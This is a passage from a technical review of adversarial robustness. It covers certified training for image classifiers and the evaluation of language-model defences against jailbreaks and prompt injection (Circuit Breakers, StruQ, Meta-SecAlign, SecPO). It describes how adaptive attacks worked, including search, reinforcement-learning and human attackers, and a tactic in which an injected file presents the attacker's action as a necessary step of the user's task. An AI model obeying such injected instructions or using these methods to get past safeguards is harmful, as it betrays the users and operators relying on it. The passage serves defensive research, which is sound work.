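$$\frac{\big(1+M\rho^2/N^2\big)\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}+1,$$

where the σᵢ are the *singular values* of W, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. The bound falls as the training radius ε grows, although the test attack never touches the embeddings. The proof idealises training in much the same way as Fu and colleagues' theorem, and it also assumes an embedding with no more dimensions than the input.

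A one-dimensional case shows how the protection comes about. With inputs of variance 1, a very large N and an embedding that multiplies each input by σ, Fu and Wang's solution predicts

$$\hat y=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon^2}\,w x$$

when the correct answer is wx. At ε = 0 the prediction is right. At ε = σ the model gives half the correct answer, and at ε = 3σ a tenth of it. An attacker who shifts the examples changes the prediction by an amount that shrinks by the same factor. The model becomes robust by paying less attention to its prompt, and in the limit it always answers zero. The constant term in the bound allows for the error this causes.

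The closest equivalent in a language model would be one that refuses everything, which is consistent with the loss of helpfulness that often comes with CAT. In this simple model, only the ratio of ε to σ matters, so doubling the embedding matrix along with the radius would not change the prediction. The theorem therefore gives a reason why embedding perturbations can reduce sensitivity to changed inputs, but it does not show that a language model will learn to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

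The bound is smallest when no singular value is very large or very small, so Fu and Wang added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. They tested the result, ER-CAT, on six language models. For Vicuna-7B, ER-CAT raised the share of answers that a judge preferred to those of an older reference model from 37% with CAT to 65%, but it also raised GCG's success rate from 12.6% to 16.4%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered GCG's success rate from 3.4% to 2.4%, but it also lowered the share of preferred answers from 46% to 30%.

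The improvements are hard to attribute to the penalty, because ER-CAT also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 instead of CAT's 0.5, which could by itself make a model more helpful and less robust. Varying the penalty's strength from 0.2 to 1.0 had no consistent effect on helpfulness or robustness.

### When fixed text worked better

Most of these experiments concern jailbreaks. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found embedding perturbations less useful against prompt injections. It compared several ways of training Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one reply to another. The baseline used injections from fixed text templates. The six continuous versions added ten trainable vectors to each injection and optimised them for five or ten gradient steps to make the model follow the injection.

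The test used six fixed templates on 9,160 examples and counted an example as broken if any template worked. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

| Training injections | Gradient steps | Attack success rate | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 98.1% | 46.5% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% |
| Vectors at random places in the injection | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% |
| | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% |
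| Vectors between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% |
| | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% |
| Vectors at the end of the injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% |
| | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% |

All six versions resisted most injections, but none did better than the fixed text. Taking more steps always lowered the attack success rate, which suggests that the strength of the search did matter here. But it also lowered the MMLU-Pro score, by almost half in the worst case. Chen and colleagues therefore trained on text attacks that a language model had improved through repeated attempts, pointing out that real attackers supply text, not embeddings.

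The comparison favours the baseline, however, because the test injections resembled those it had trained on. The continuous versions might have done relatively better against attacks that adapt to the model, which usually break the baseline, but Chen and colleagues report results for these versions only on fixed templates. The set-up also differs from CAT, which shifts the vectors of an existing prompt within a small ball without adding any. The experiment shows that, for one model, six ways of adding vectors failed to improve on a baseline that needs little compute. It doesn't show that continuous training can't protect against injections.

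### Converting embeddings back into tokens

An evaluator who has broken a model with altered embeddings may want to know whether a typed attack could do the same. The obvious method is to replace each altered vector v with the token whose embedding is nearest:

$$t^*=\arg\min_{t}\lVert v-E(t)\rVert_2.$$

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model*, optimised vectors that kept a reasoning model from finishing its answers, then replaced each vector with its nearest token. The attack no longer worked, and its loss typically returned to the level it had before optimisation. The nearest token was often too far from the vector for the attack to work. Adding noise or repeatedly converting to tokens during the optimisation did not fully solve the problem.

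A model may still be vulnerable to text when an attack on its embeddings cannot be converted into tokens. Suppose that token embeddings are points on a line, with tokens at 0, 1 and 2, and that the model fails on inputs between 0.3 and 0.4 and between 1.9 and 2.1. A gradient attack that starts at 0 stops in the first region, at 0.35. The nearest token is 0, which is harmless, so the conversion fails. The token at 2 would make the model fail, but the evaluator never tries it.

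In a real model, converting 20 vectors to tokens tests only one of about 10^90 possible texts. It also rounds each vector separately, although each token's effect depends on the others. A success would be a real attack, but the failure shows only that this sequence does not work.

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) offers further evidence that embedding attacks and text attacks exploit different weaknesses. It optimised prefixes of 80 embeddings, each against one language model, then tested them on other models with the same number of embedding dimensions. The prefixes did not appear to work on the other models, even when they had worked well on the original, whereas earlier research had found that text jailbreaks often transfer. This difference is partly expected, because two models can read the same words without assigning the same meaning to a vector. Even so, an attack that depends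 on one model's embedding space is a poor guide to what people can achieve by typing, and its failure does not remove the need to search for text attacks.

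## Loose bounds in training, proofs in evaluation

An attack's failure doesn't prove that an image is safe, however long the attack runs. A *verifier* can prove this by calculating bounds on the network's outputs across the entire perturbation set. If even the worst output within those bounds gives the right answer, no allowed attack can succeed. Such a proof is called a *certificate*, and *certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs for which a verifier finds one.

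Let m(x′) be the network's margin on an altered image x′, meaning the correct class's score minus the highest score of any other class, and let m* be the smallest margin in the perturbation set. An attack finds an allowed image x_adv, whose margin can't be lower than m*. A verifier approaches m* from below, with a number $\underline{m}$ that it can prove is no higher:

$$\underline{m} \;\le\; m^* \;\le\; m(x_{\text{adv}})$$

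A lower bound that always satisfies the first inequality is *sound*, and it is *tight* if it lies close to m*. The verifier certifies the image if $\underline{m}$ is above zero. If the bound is loose, it may be negative for a robust image, and the verifier will then fail to certify that image. With a sound bound, however, the verifier never certifies a vulnerable image. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while accuracy under a valid attack is an upper bound.

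*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports both figures for CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 2/255. On average, the verifier certified 64.4% of test images and AutoAttack left 70.6% correct, so true robust accuracy lies in between. An adversarially trained network kept 73.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier, with up to ten minutes per image, certified only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. This network may be more robust than the others, but the verifier can't show it. *Certified training* aims to produce networks whose robustness a verifier can prove.

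### Intervals in a two-neuron network

The simplest way to get a sound bound is *interval bound propagation* (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each neuron could take. If the intervals entering a linear layer have centres c and half-widths r, those leaving it have centres Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval.

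Suppose an attacker can set two inputs, x₁ and x₂, anywhere between −1 and 1. The network has two neurons,

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2),$$

and its margin is 3.5 − a − b. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ range from −2 to 2, so each neuron outputs something between 0 and 2. So far the intervals are exact. The overestimate comes when IBP adds them, because it allows a and b to be 2 at the same time, which gives a margin of −0.5. In reality, a = 2 requires x₂ = 1, while b = 2 requires x₂ = −1. The sum never exceeds 2, and the margin never falls below 1.5.

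A *linear relaxation* keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. Between −2 and 2, ReLU(v) is at most v/2 + 1. Adding this bound for the two neurons cancels x₂ and leaves a + b ≤ x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. *Branch and bound* splits the problem according to whether each ReLU's input is positive. The network is linear in each of the four cases, which gives the exact maximum of 2. With n neurons whose inputs could be positive or negative, there can be 2ⁿ cases, which is why exact verification can take so long.

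| Method | Largest a + b | Smallest margin | Certificate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 4 | −0.5 | No |
| Linear relaxation | 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 2 | 1.5 | Yes |

IBP's errors build up from layer to layer. Müller, Eckert and colleagues (2022) found in *Certified Training* that most linear and convolutional layers widened the intervals by a factor of 10 to 100.

Certified training computes the loss from the bounds instead of from an attack. If the bounds are sound, this loss is at least as high as the true worst-case loss, and lowering it pushes the network towards weights that keep the intervals narrow. Müller and colleagues found that, according to IBP, 65.5% of the ReLUs in a PGD-trained network could switch between active and inactive within the ball, compared with 1.2% in an IBP-trained network. A verifier therefore has far fewer ReLUs to split into cases in the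 IBP-trained network. But narrow intervals also restrict what the network can learn, and IBP-trained networks are much less accurate on unaltered images.

### The paradox of certified training

Tighter bounds certify more images on a given network, so one would expect them to train better networks too. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues compared five relaxations, using each for both training and verification. The table gives their results for a convolutional network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, at ε = 0.3. They measured tightness on an ordinarily trained network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. *Sensitivity* describes how complicated the bound becomes as a function of the weights.

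| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous? | Low sensitivity? | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% |

Training with the loosest relaxation produced the best network here and in four of the other five combinations of dataset and network. Jovanović and colleagues prove that, with a perfect optimiser, a strictly tighter relaxation would do at least as well as a looser one. hBox is strictly tighter than IBP but did worse, so the cause must be imperfect optimisation.

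They blame two properties of the training loss, the first of which is discontinuity. CROWN uses one of two lower bounds for a ReLU, depending on whether its input interval extends further above or below zero. Suppose the output is ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1 and a single weight w. CROWN's lower bound is 1 for w between −1 and 0, but just above zero it drops to w. At w = 0.1 the bound is 0.1. Moving w back to zero would raise the bound to 1, but the gradient points towards a larger w because it contains no information about the jump.

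The other property is sensitivity, which describes how the bounds change as the network's weights change. When the first layer's weights move along a line, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear, while those of DeepZ and CROWN are ratios of polynomials, with degrees of up to 60,000 in a network with three linear layers of 100 neurons. Such functions can have many poor local optima where training gets stuck.

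Comparing five relaxations can't isolate the effect of these causes, because the relaxations also differ in other ways. A more controlled experiment artificially widened IBP's intervals, with jumps at an adjustable frequency. At one level of looseness, raising the frequency lowered certified accuracy on MNIST from 78.3% to 11.3%, about the score of a classifier that always answers "1". This shows that discontinuities can ruin training, but not that they explain the whole difference between CROWN and IBP.

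### Smoothing the loss

If an irregular loss causes the paradox, smoothing the loss should remove it. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over small random changes to them:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\eta)\big].$$

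The average is continuous even where L jumps. Their first method, PGPE, estimates its slope without computing gradients, much as SPSA does, but it changes the weights instead of the image. They used one precise verifier for every network, so a tight relaxation had no advantage at the verification stage. The table gives certified accuracy for a small convolutional network. (They used DeepPoly, which is mathematically identical to CROWN.)

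| Dataset and radius | IBP, ordinary gradients | CROWN, ordinary gradients | IBP, smoothed | CROWN, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 91.5% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.2% | 66.7% | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.7% | 36.7% | 34.1% | 39.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% | 22.2% |

IBP did best in every comparison that used ordinary gradients, and CROWN did best in every one that used smoothing. This supports the explanation, although two of the four leads are under half a point. At the larger radii, IBP with ordinary gradients still beat everything else. PGPE may be part of the reason, since it estimates the gradient from a limited number of random directions, and IBP also did worse with it.

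A second method, RGS, averages ordinary gradients at two randomly shifted sets of weights and runs up to 40 times faster. On a larger network at 2/255, it raised CROWN's certified accuracy from 53.2% to 54.9%, compared with 53.8% for the best IBP-based method. CROWN still takes too much computation for the record-setting seven-layer networks. Balauca and colleagues also say that other causes of the paradox may remain.

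### Training on bounds that don't hold

The most successful methods based on IBP reduce its overestimates by giving up soundness during training. *TAPS* (2023) describes this as trading a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss for an estimate that is more precise on average.

Müller and colleagues' method, SABR, computes intervals for only a small box inside the ball:

1. Choose a fraction λ of the radius, for example 0.05.
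2. Run PGD in the full ball to find an image with a high loss.
3. Place a box of radius λε around that image, shifting it if necessary so that it stays inside the ball.
4. Propagate intervals for this box and train on the resulting loss.

In the two-neuron network, suppose the attack finds the point (1, 1) and λ is 0.1. The box is then centred at (0.9, 0.9), and within it a is at most 2 and b at most 0.2. The estimated margin is 1.3, much closer to the true minimum of 1.5 than IBP's −0.5 is. But if the attack had stayed at its starting point (0, 0), the estimate would have been 3.1, which is above the true minimum and therefore unsound. For a CIFAR-10 image and λ = 0.05, the box covers about 10^−3997 of the ball's volume.

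MTL-IBP, from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* (2023), mixes the two kinds of loss:

$$(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{attack}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

At α = 0 this is adversarial training, and at α = 1 it is IBP. In between, the mixture can be lower than the worst-case loss if the attack misses the worst input. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) also loosens the attack term. It trains the network to give the same answer on an attacked image as an adversarially trained "teacher" gives on the original, so this term is not a formal lower bound on the worst-case loss.

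To compare such methods fairly, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned each one with 300 training runs per benchmark. They list two settings for each method, and the table shows the one with the higher certified accuracy.

| Dataset and radius | Method | Unaltered images | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% |
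| | SABR | 80.2% | 64.4% |
| | MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 51.0% | 35.4% |
| | SABR | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| | MTL-IBP | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 32.1% | 21.6% |
| | SABR | 40.6% | 28.9% |
| | MTL-IBP | 39.8% | 30.7% |

At the small radii, unsound training raised certified accuracy by seven to nine points and accuracy on unaltered images by more than seven. At 8/255 it did not improve certified accuracy, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

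### Why the certificate survives

A verifier receives the trained weights, an image and the full perturbation set. Its proof is about the function those weights compute and doesn't depend on how training chose them. If training on the small boxes left the network vulnerable elsewhere in the ball, the verifier will fail to certify the affected images. Bad training therefore lowers certified accuracy but can't produce a false certificate.

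As Müller and colleagues reduced λ in their experiments, certified accuracy under a precise verifier first rose, because the networks became more accurate, then fell once the training no longer constrained them enough. Under IBP verification it dropped almost immediately, even though the training also used intervals. SABR therefore depends on a verifier much tighter than its own training bound.

A sound verifier is also immune to gradient masking, because misleading gradients can't push a sound lower bound above the true smallest margin. But the proof depends on the verifier's software being correct. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. An early-stage tool did so 955 times, and the winner, α,β-CROWN,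 did so once while correctly settling 3,164 cases. Many verifiers also model networks in exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers, so results can be wrong when the margin is almost zero. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require proofs that others can check.

### What verifiers can certify today

Ladner and colleagues also give results for six recent networks trained with MTL-IBP. The verifier, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test images. The last column adds the images on which the verifier ran out of time, so true robust accuracy on the test set lies between the figures in the last two columns.

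| Dataset and radius | Network | Unaltered images | Certified | Certified or undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 72.6% |
| | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 36.8% |
| | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 30.2% |
| | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 32.4% |

At 8/255, the verifier determines true robust accuracy to within 1.4 points, which no attack could do alone. At 2/255, it can't rank the two networks by robustness. The wide network has lower certified accuracy but could still be more robust, because the verifier left 14% of its images undecided.

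These guarantees reduce accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, De Palma's adversarially trained network classified 78.2% of unaltered images correctly, while the certifiable network that learned from it classified 55.1% correctly. Some of the loss may be specific to standard ReLU networks. Müller and colleagues cite SortNet, whose architecture limits how fast its outputs can change, as reaching 40.4% certified accuracy at 8/255 and 54.8% accuracy on unaltered images.

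Certified accuracy can also overstate how well a network will do on new images. Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's usual practice of tuning on the test set. When they tuned on separate validation images, the results at 2/255 were always worse. The certificates for the test images remain valid, but the share of test images certified is a biased estimate of the share for new images.

Scale is the hardest limit. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their selected MTL-IBP networks for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds reduced the total to 208 hours without changing which settings performed best. On ImageNet images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels, De Palma's best method certified only 14.1% of images at a radius of 1/255 and correctly classified 28.6% of the unaltered images.

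## Language-model defences tested against weak and strong attacks

Nobody can yet certify a large language model against everything an attacker might type. Schwinn and colleagues attribute this to the size of the models and the complexity of natural language. Developers therefore support claims of robustness by showing that attacks failed, and many use a *static* test, a fixed list of attacks not adapted to the model. If they also trained the model on similar attacks, a low attack success rate (ASR) may show only that the model resists attacks of that kind.

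### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Earlier evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Three of the defences add text to the prompt, four filter suspicious inputs, two rely on a check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about, and three train the model itself.

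All the attacks repeat the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, sees how the defended system responds, keeps the most promising attempts and uses them to write new ones. Nasr and colleagues ran this cycle in four ways:

- **Gradients.** They used GCG against only one defence, because they consider gradient attacks on text unreliable.
- **Reinforcement learning.** A language model makes five attempts per session, with a score after each. After many sessions, training updates its weights to favour what worked.
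- **Search.** A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and a second model rates the results from 1 to 10. The attack may query the target up to 800 times per case.
- **People.** More than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

These attacks adapt to the target's responses, and some also use knowledge of the defence. For example, the defence MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless substitute task, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time when the attacker did not know how the defence worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker had a description of it.

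The results can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each one and mostly kept the benchmark its developers had used. Automated attackers also learned to exploit the scoring. In one test, the attacker raised its score by repeating the phrase it was trying to make the model say, which made the model more likely to echo it but showed little about security. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

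People were the most effective attackers. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attack attempted, at least one person succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This compares one run of the search with the combined efforts of many people, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did better than the search, at 75%.

### Circuit Breakers

The defence Circuit Breakers, introduced in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), trains the model's internal representations to move away from the original model's when the output is harmful and to stay close to them for ordinary requests and refusals. The model should then be unable to finish a harmful answer, whichever prompt started it. GCG's success rate fell from 88.7% to 11.2% on a Mistral model and from 44.5% to 2.5% on Llama-3-8B.

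The developers also reported high robustness to attacks that change the input embeddings without limit. High robustness to an unrestricted attack is a warning sign that the attack may have been weak. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) made a few simple changes to the embedding attack and reached an attack success rate of 100% in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*.

This refuted the claim about embeddings, but an embedding attack can use inputs that no typed text produces, so the result doesn't show that a typed jailbreak would succeed. Nasr and colleagues later tested typed text with their reinforcement-learning attack, which succeeded on 100% of the harmful requests they took from the HarmBench benchmark. The manual checks are an important part of the evidence because the attacker's score included the output of HarmBench's own classifier, so the attacker could have learned to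 fool the classifier instead of the model.

### StruQ

The other two trained defences target prompt injection. Sizhe Chen and David Wagner worked on both, and on the later method SecPO, with different co-authors.

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) separates the developer's instructions from the data the model should process. A program marks the two parts with reserved tokens and deletes any copies of these markers from the data. The model learns to follow instructions only in the first part. Half of its training examples are left unaltered. A quarter have another instruction appended to the data, and another quarter have a fake reply before the added instruction, as if the model had already finished its task. Examples without a data part stay unaltered. Making these injections takes almost no computation, because the program only joins existing pieces of text.

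The table shows how often attacks made the model print a chosen phrase. In TAP, a language model writes and refines injections through a branching search.

| Attack | Llama, undefended | Llama, StruQ | Mistral, undefended | Mistral, StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written attacks (highest rate) | 96% | 1% | 96% | 2% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ's own paper thus showed its weakness. Chen and colleagues suggest that StruQ resists injections written without regard to the task, like those in its training data, but not injections tailored to a particular task. TAP produced injections against the StruQ models, and 68% of them were closely related in meaning to the developer's instruction.

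The reinforcement-learning attack by Nasr and colleagues succeeded in every case they tested, usually by imitating instructions from the system's operator. It placed its text before the data, whereas StruQ's training injections always came after it. The result is still valid, because the threat model lets the attacker change the data freely. But some of the attack's advantage may have come from the new position rather than the optimisation.

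### Meta-SecAlign

SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, uses DPO to make the model prefer a reply to the user's task over a reply to the injection. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained this way with injections only at the end of the data learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, even when that instruction came from the user.

They tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as e-mail and a calendar. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way completed 15.5% of the tasks, compared with 59.8% before training. No injections succeeded, but an agent that often does nothing is hard to hijack. When about half the injections came at the beginning of the data instead, the model completed 84.5% of the tasks and the ASR was 1.9%.

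Meta-SecAlign combines these varied positions with training replies written by the original model. Its injections are still simple and don't adapt to the model. Nasr and colleagues compared AgentDojo's fixed injections with their search attack on 80 cases. The last column gives the median number of queries among successful attacks. PIGuard is a filter that looks for injections.

| Model | Added defence | Static ASR | Search ASR | Median queries |
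|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | None | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | MELON | 0% | 84% | 77 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |

Nasr and colleagues conclude that Meta-SecAlign gives essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That is fair for attackers who can try hundreds of times, but the training raised the median number of queries from 14 to 37. It could therefore help if an attacker gets only a few attempts, for example because the system blocks repeated ones.

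Chen and colleagues had also tested Meta-SecAlign with GCG, an attack that uses the model's weights. On another benchmark, GCG succeeded 20.7% of the time against the 8-billion-parameter version and 47.1% against the 70-billion-parameter one. Later searches that used only the 8-billion-parameter model's replies succeeded far more often than GCG, so access to the weights doesn't guarantee a strong attack. In a revised version of their paper, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model remains vulnerable to strong adaptive attacks.

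### SecPO

Chen and colleagues (2026) designed SecPO to correct Meta-SecAlign's weak training attack and flawed loss. They used Meta-SecAlign as the fixed-text baseline in their experiments with perturbed embeddings.

For each training example, the program searches for an injection that works against the current model. A language model runs eight separate searches of 30 rounds each, revising the injection using a judge's scores and suggestions. The program keeps the best of the 240 attempts and trains on it whether or not it succeeded. With 19,157 examples, the search requires about 4.6 million replies from the model. Training Llama-3.1-8B took 18 hours on 16 graphics processors.

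The new loss differs from DPO in only one place. Let x′ be an input with an injection, y a reply to the user's task and ŷ a reply to the injection. With $p_0$ for the undefended model and σ for the logistic function, both methods minimise

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x')}{p_0(y\mid z)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(\hat y\mid x')}{p_0(\hat y\mid z)}\right).$$

DPO sets z to the injected input x′, while SecPO sets it to the same input without the injection. DPO therefore compares the model with one that often obeys injections, so a small improvement can look like a large one. SecPO compares it with the undefended model's behaviour when nobody is attacking, which is how an ideal model would behave under attack.

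Suppose the undefended model gives ŷ a log-probability 50 higher than y's when the injection is present, and 50 lower when it is absent. The model in training gives the two replies equal probability, and β is 0.1, as in the experiments. The expression in brackets is then 5 under DPO and −5 under SecPO. Both losses push the model in the same direction, but the push is σ(−5), or 0.7% of its maximum, under DPO and σ(5), or 99.3%, under SecPO. DPO therefore almost stops correcting the model while it is still equally likely to give either reply.

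The evaluation attacks differ from the training attack. Genetic is a version of the search by Nasr and colleagues. Genetic and TAP can each try up to 800 injections per example. PISmith uses reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker against each defended model, then makes ten attempts per example. The static test is the six-template test from the embedding experiments, which takes its examples from the SEP benchmark. The adaptive attacks use 1,024 of these examples.

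An attack counts as successful only if three language models, voting three times each, all agree that the target model followed the injected instruction. This strict rule could miss some successes, but it made no errors on 1,024 replies that Chen and colleagues checked by hand.

| Model and training | Static | Genetic | TAP | PISmith |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B** | | | | |
| Undefended | 98.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
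| Meta-SecAlign (simple injections, DPO) | 1.8% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Optimised injections, DPO | 2.3% | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Optimised injections, SecPO loss | 1.4% | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |
| **Qwen3.6-27B** | | | | |
| Undefended | 98.9% | 100% | 100% | 98.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign (simple injections, DPO) | 2.9% | 93.7% | 90.1% | 94.0% |
| Stored injections, DPO | 5.5% | 60.9% | 46.5% | 6.5% |
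| Stored injections, SecPO loss | 1.8% | 13.3% | 12.5% | 1.8% |

On the 8-billion-parameter model, the attack success rates for Meta-SecAlign and SecPO differ by less than half a percentage point in the static test, but by 72 to 88 points under the adaptive attacks. SecPO's low adaptive rates are informative because the same attacks broke the undefended model almost every time and Meta-SecAlign nearly as often. SecPO's gains also didn't come from refusing ordinary tasks, since the Llama model averaged 47.5% on six tests of ordinary ability after SecPO training, compared with 46.9% when undefended.

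### Stronger injections or a better loss

The rows that combine optimised injections with DPO help separate the effect of stronger training injections from that of the new loss. On Llama, the stronger injections reduced Genetic's success rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and the new loss reduced it further to 12.3%. The loss made more difference on Qwen, where the injections reduced Genetic's rate from 93.7% to 60.9% and the loss then reduced it to 13.3%. Against PISmith, the injections accounted for most of the improvement on both models.

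Both changes matter, but these comparisons leave out a fourth combination, the SecPO loss with simple injections, so we can't tell how much the loss would help on its own. The loss gives more weight to examples on which an injection strongly influenced the undefended model, so it might help less when the injections are weak. The published confidence intervals, such as 10.4% to 14.5% for the 12.3% figure, reflect the limited number of test examples but not variation between training runs.

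### Reusing injections from another model

Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen model on stored injections that the search had found against Llama, which avoided running the computationally intensive search again. They paired these injections with replies generated by Qwen and kept the collection fixed during training. Training took seven hours on eight graphics processors.

This departs from the min-max scheme, in which the attack targets the current model. Nasr and colleagues write that only attacks optimised inside the training loop have produced meaningful robustness. The Qwen results are an exception, because the search had optimised the injections against a different, smaller model. With the SecPO loss, the three adaptive attacks succeeded 9.2% of the time on average, compared with 92.6% for Meta-SecAlign.

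A second experiment isolates the effect of the injections more cleanly. Chen and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen with SecOPD, another method for training models against injections, on datasets that differed only in their injections. Replacing the original injections with the stored ones reduced Genetic's success rate from 86.7% to 34.4% and PISmith's from 9.0% to 0.4%.

The stored injections are ordinary sentences written to persuade a model, which may explain why they remain useful. Two models trained on similar text may be vulnerable to the same kinds of persuasion, whereas a perturbed embedding is meaningful only in the model it came from. Simple injections are also ordinary sentences, though, so the search must have contributed to the stored injections' usefulness.

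Reusing stored injections probably weakens the defence, but nobody has measured by how much. With DPO, the Genetic attack succeeded 60.9% of the time against Qwen trained on stored injections, about twice its rate against Llama trained on fresh ones. The models differ in many other ways, however, so reuse may not explain the gap. A direct comparison would require running the full search against Qwen during training.

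### What the low success rates leave open

The results are for three attacks run separately, but a real attacker could use all of them. On Llama, the combined success rate could be anywhere from 12.3%, if Genetic breaks every example that the other two break, to 31.5%, if no two attacks break the same example.

All three attacks were new to the model, but Genetic and TAP resemble the training attack because in each a language model proposes injections and improves them using feedback. PISmith is less similar. The defended Qwen model also resisted an attack that writes instructions onto images, although its defensive training used only text. The evaluation did not include human attackers, who did better than automated search in the comparison by Nasr and colleagues.

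Chen and colleagues examined 147 attacks that still succeeded against the defended Qwen model and found that the injection often presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's own task. In one case, a project's instructions claimed that the tests would pass only if the agent also created and ran an extra file. The agent did so and completed the user's task as well. Nasr and colleagues saw the same tactic in their attacks. This tactic is hard to train against because agents often do have to act on information in the documents they read.

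The attacks in the main results use only the model's replies. Chen and colleagues exclude attackers with access to the weights, arguing that gradient attacks produce unreadable text that a filter can catch. But they have published the weights of their defended models, so anyone attacking a system built on one of them would have that access. They did run GCG, a gradient attack, on the 8-billion-parameter model, and it succeeded 5.8% of the time. This is only limited evidence of robustness, since GCG had also done much worse than search against Meta-SecAlign. Another attack, which uses the embedding weights to imitate the markers between parts of the input, succeeded 10.6% of the time with the new SecPO loss and 9.7% with DPO, so changing the loss made little difference to this attack.

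The claim also depends on the system labelling untrusted text correctly and on the user meaning no harm, so it does not cover jailbreaks. Chen and colleagues trained and tested both SecPO models without step-by-step reasoning, so the success rates may not apply when Qwen reasons before answering.

Their most realistic adaptive test used only 80 AgentDojo cases. The Genetic attack succeeded in 78.8% of them against Meta-SecAlign and 8.8% (seven cases) against the SecPO version of Qwen. The 95% confidence interval for the second rate is 3.6% to 17.2%. This sample is enough to show a large improvement over Meta-SecAlign, but not to rank SecPO against GPT-5.5, against which the attack succeeded in nine cases.

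Successful attacks on SecPO cost $34.90 on average, compared with $5.92 for Meta-SecAlign. These averages exclude failed attacks. The SecPO figure comes from only seven cases, which were presumably among the easiest to break, so the averages understate the difference between the models.

### The case for static tests

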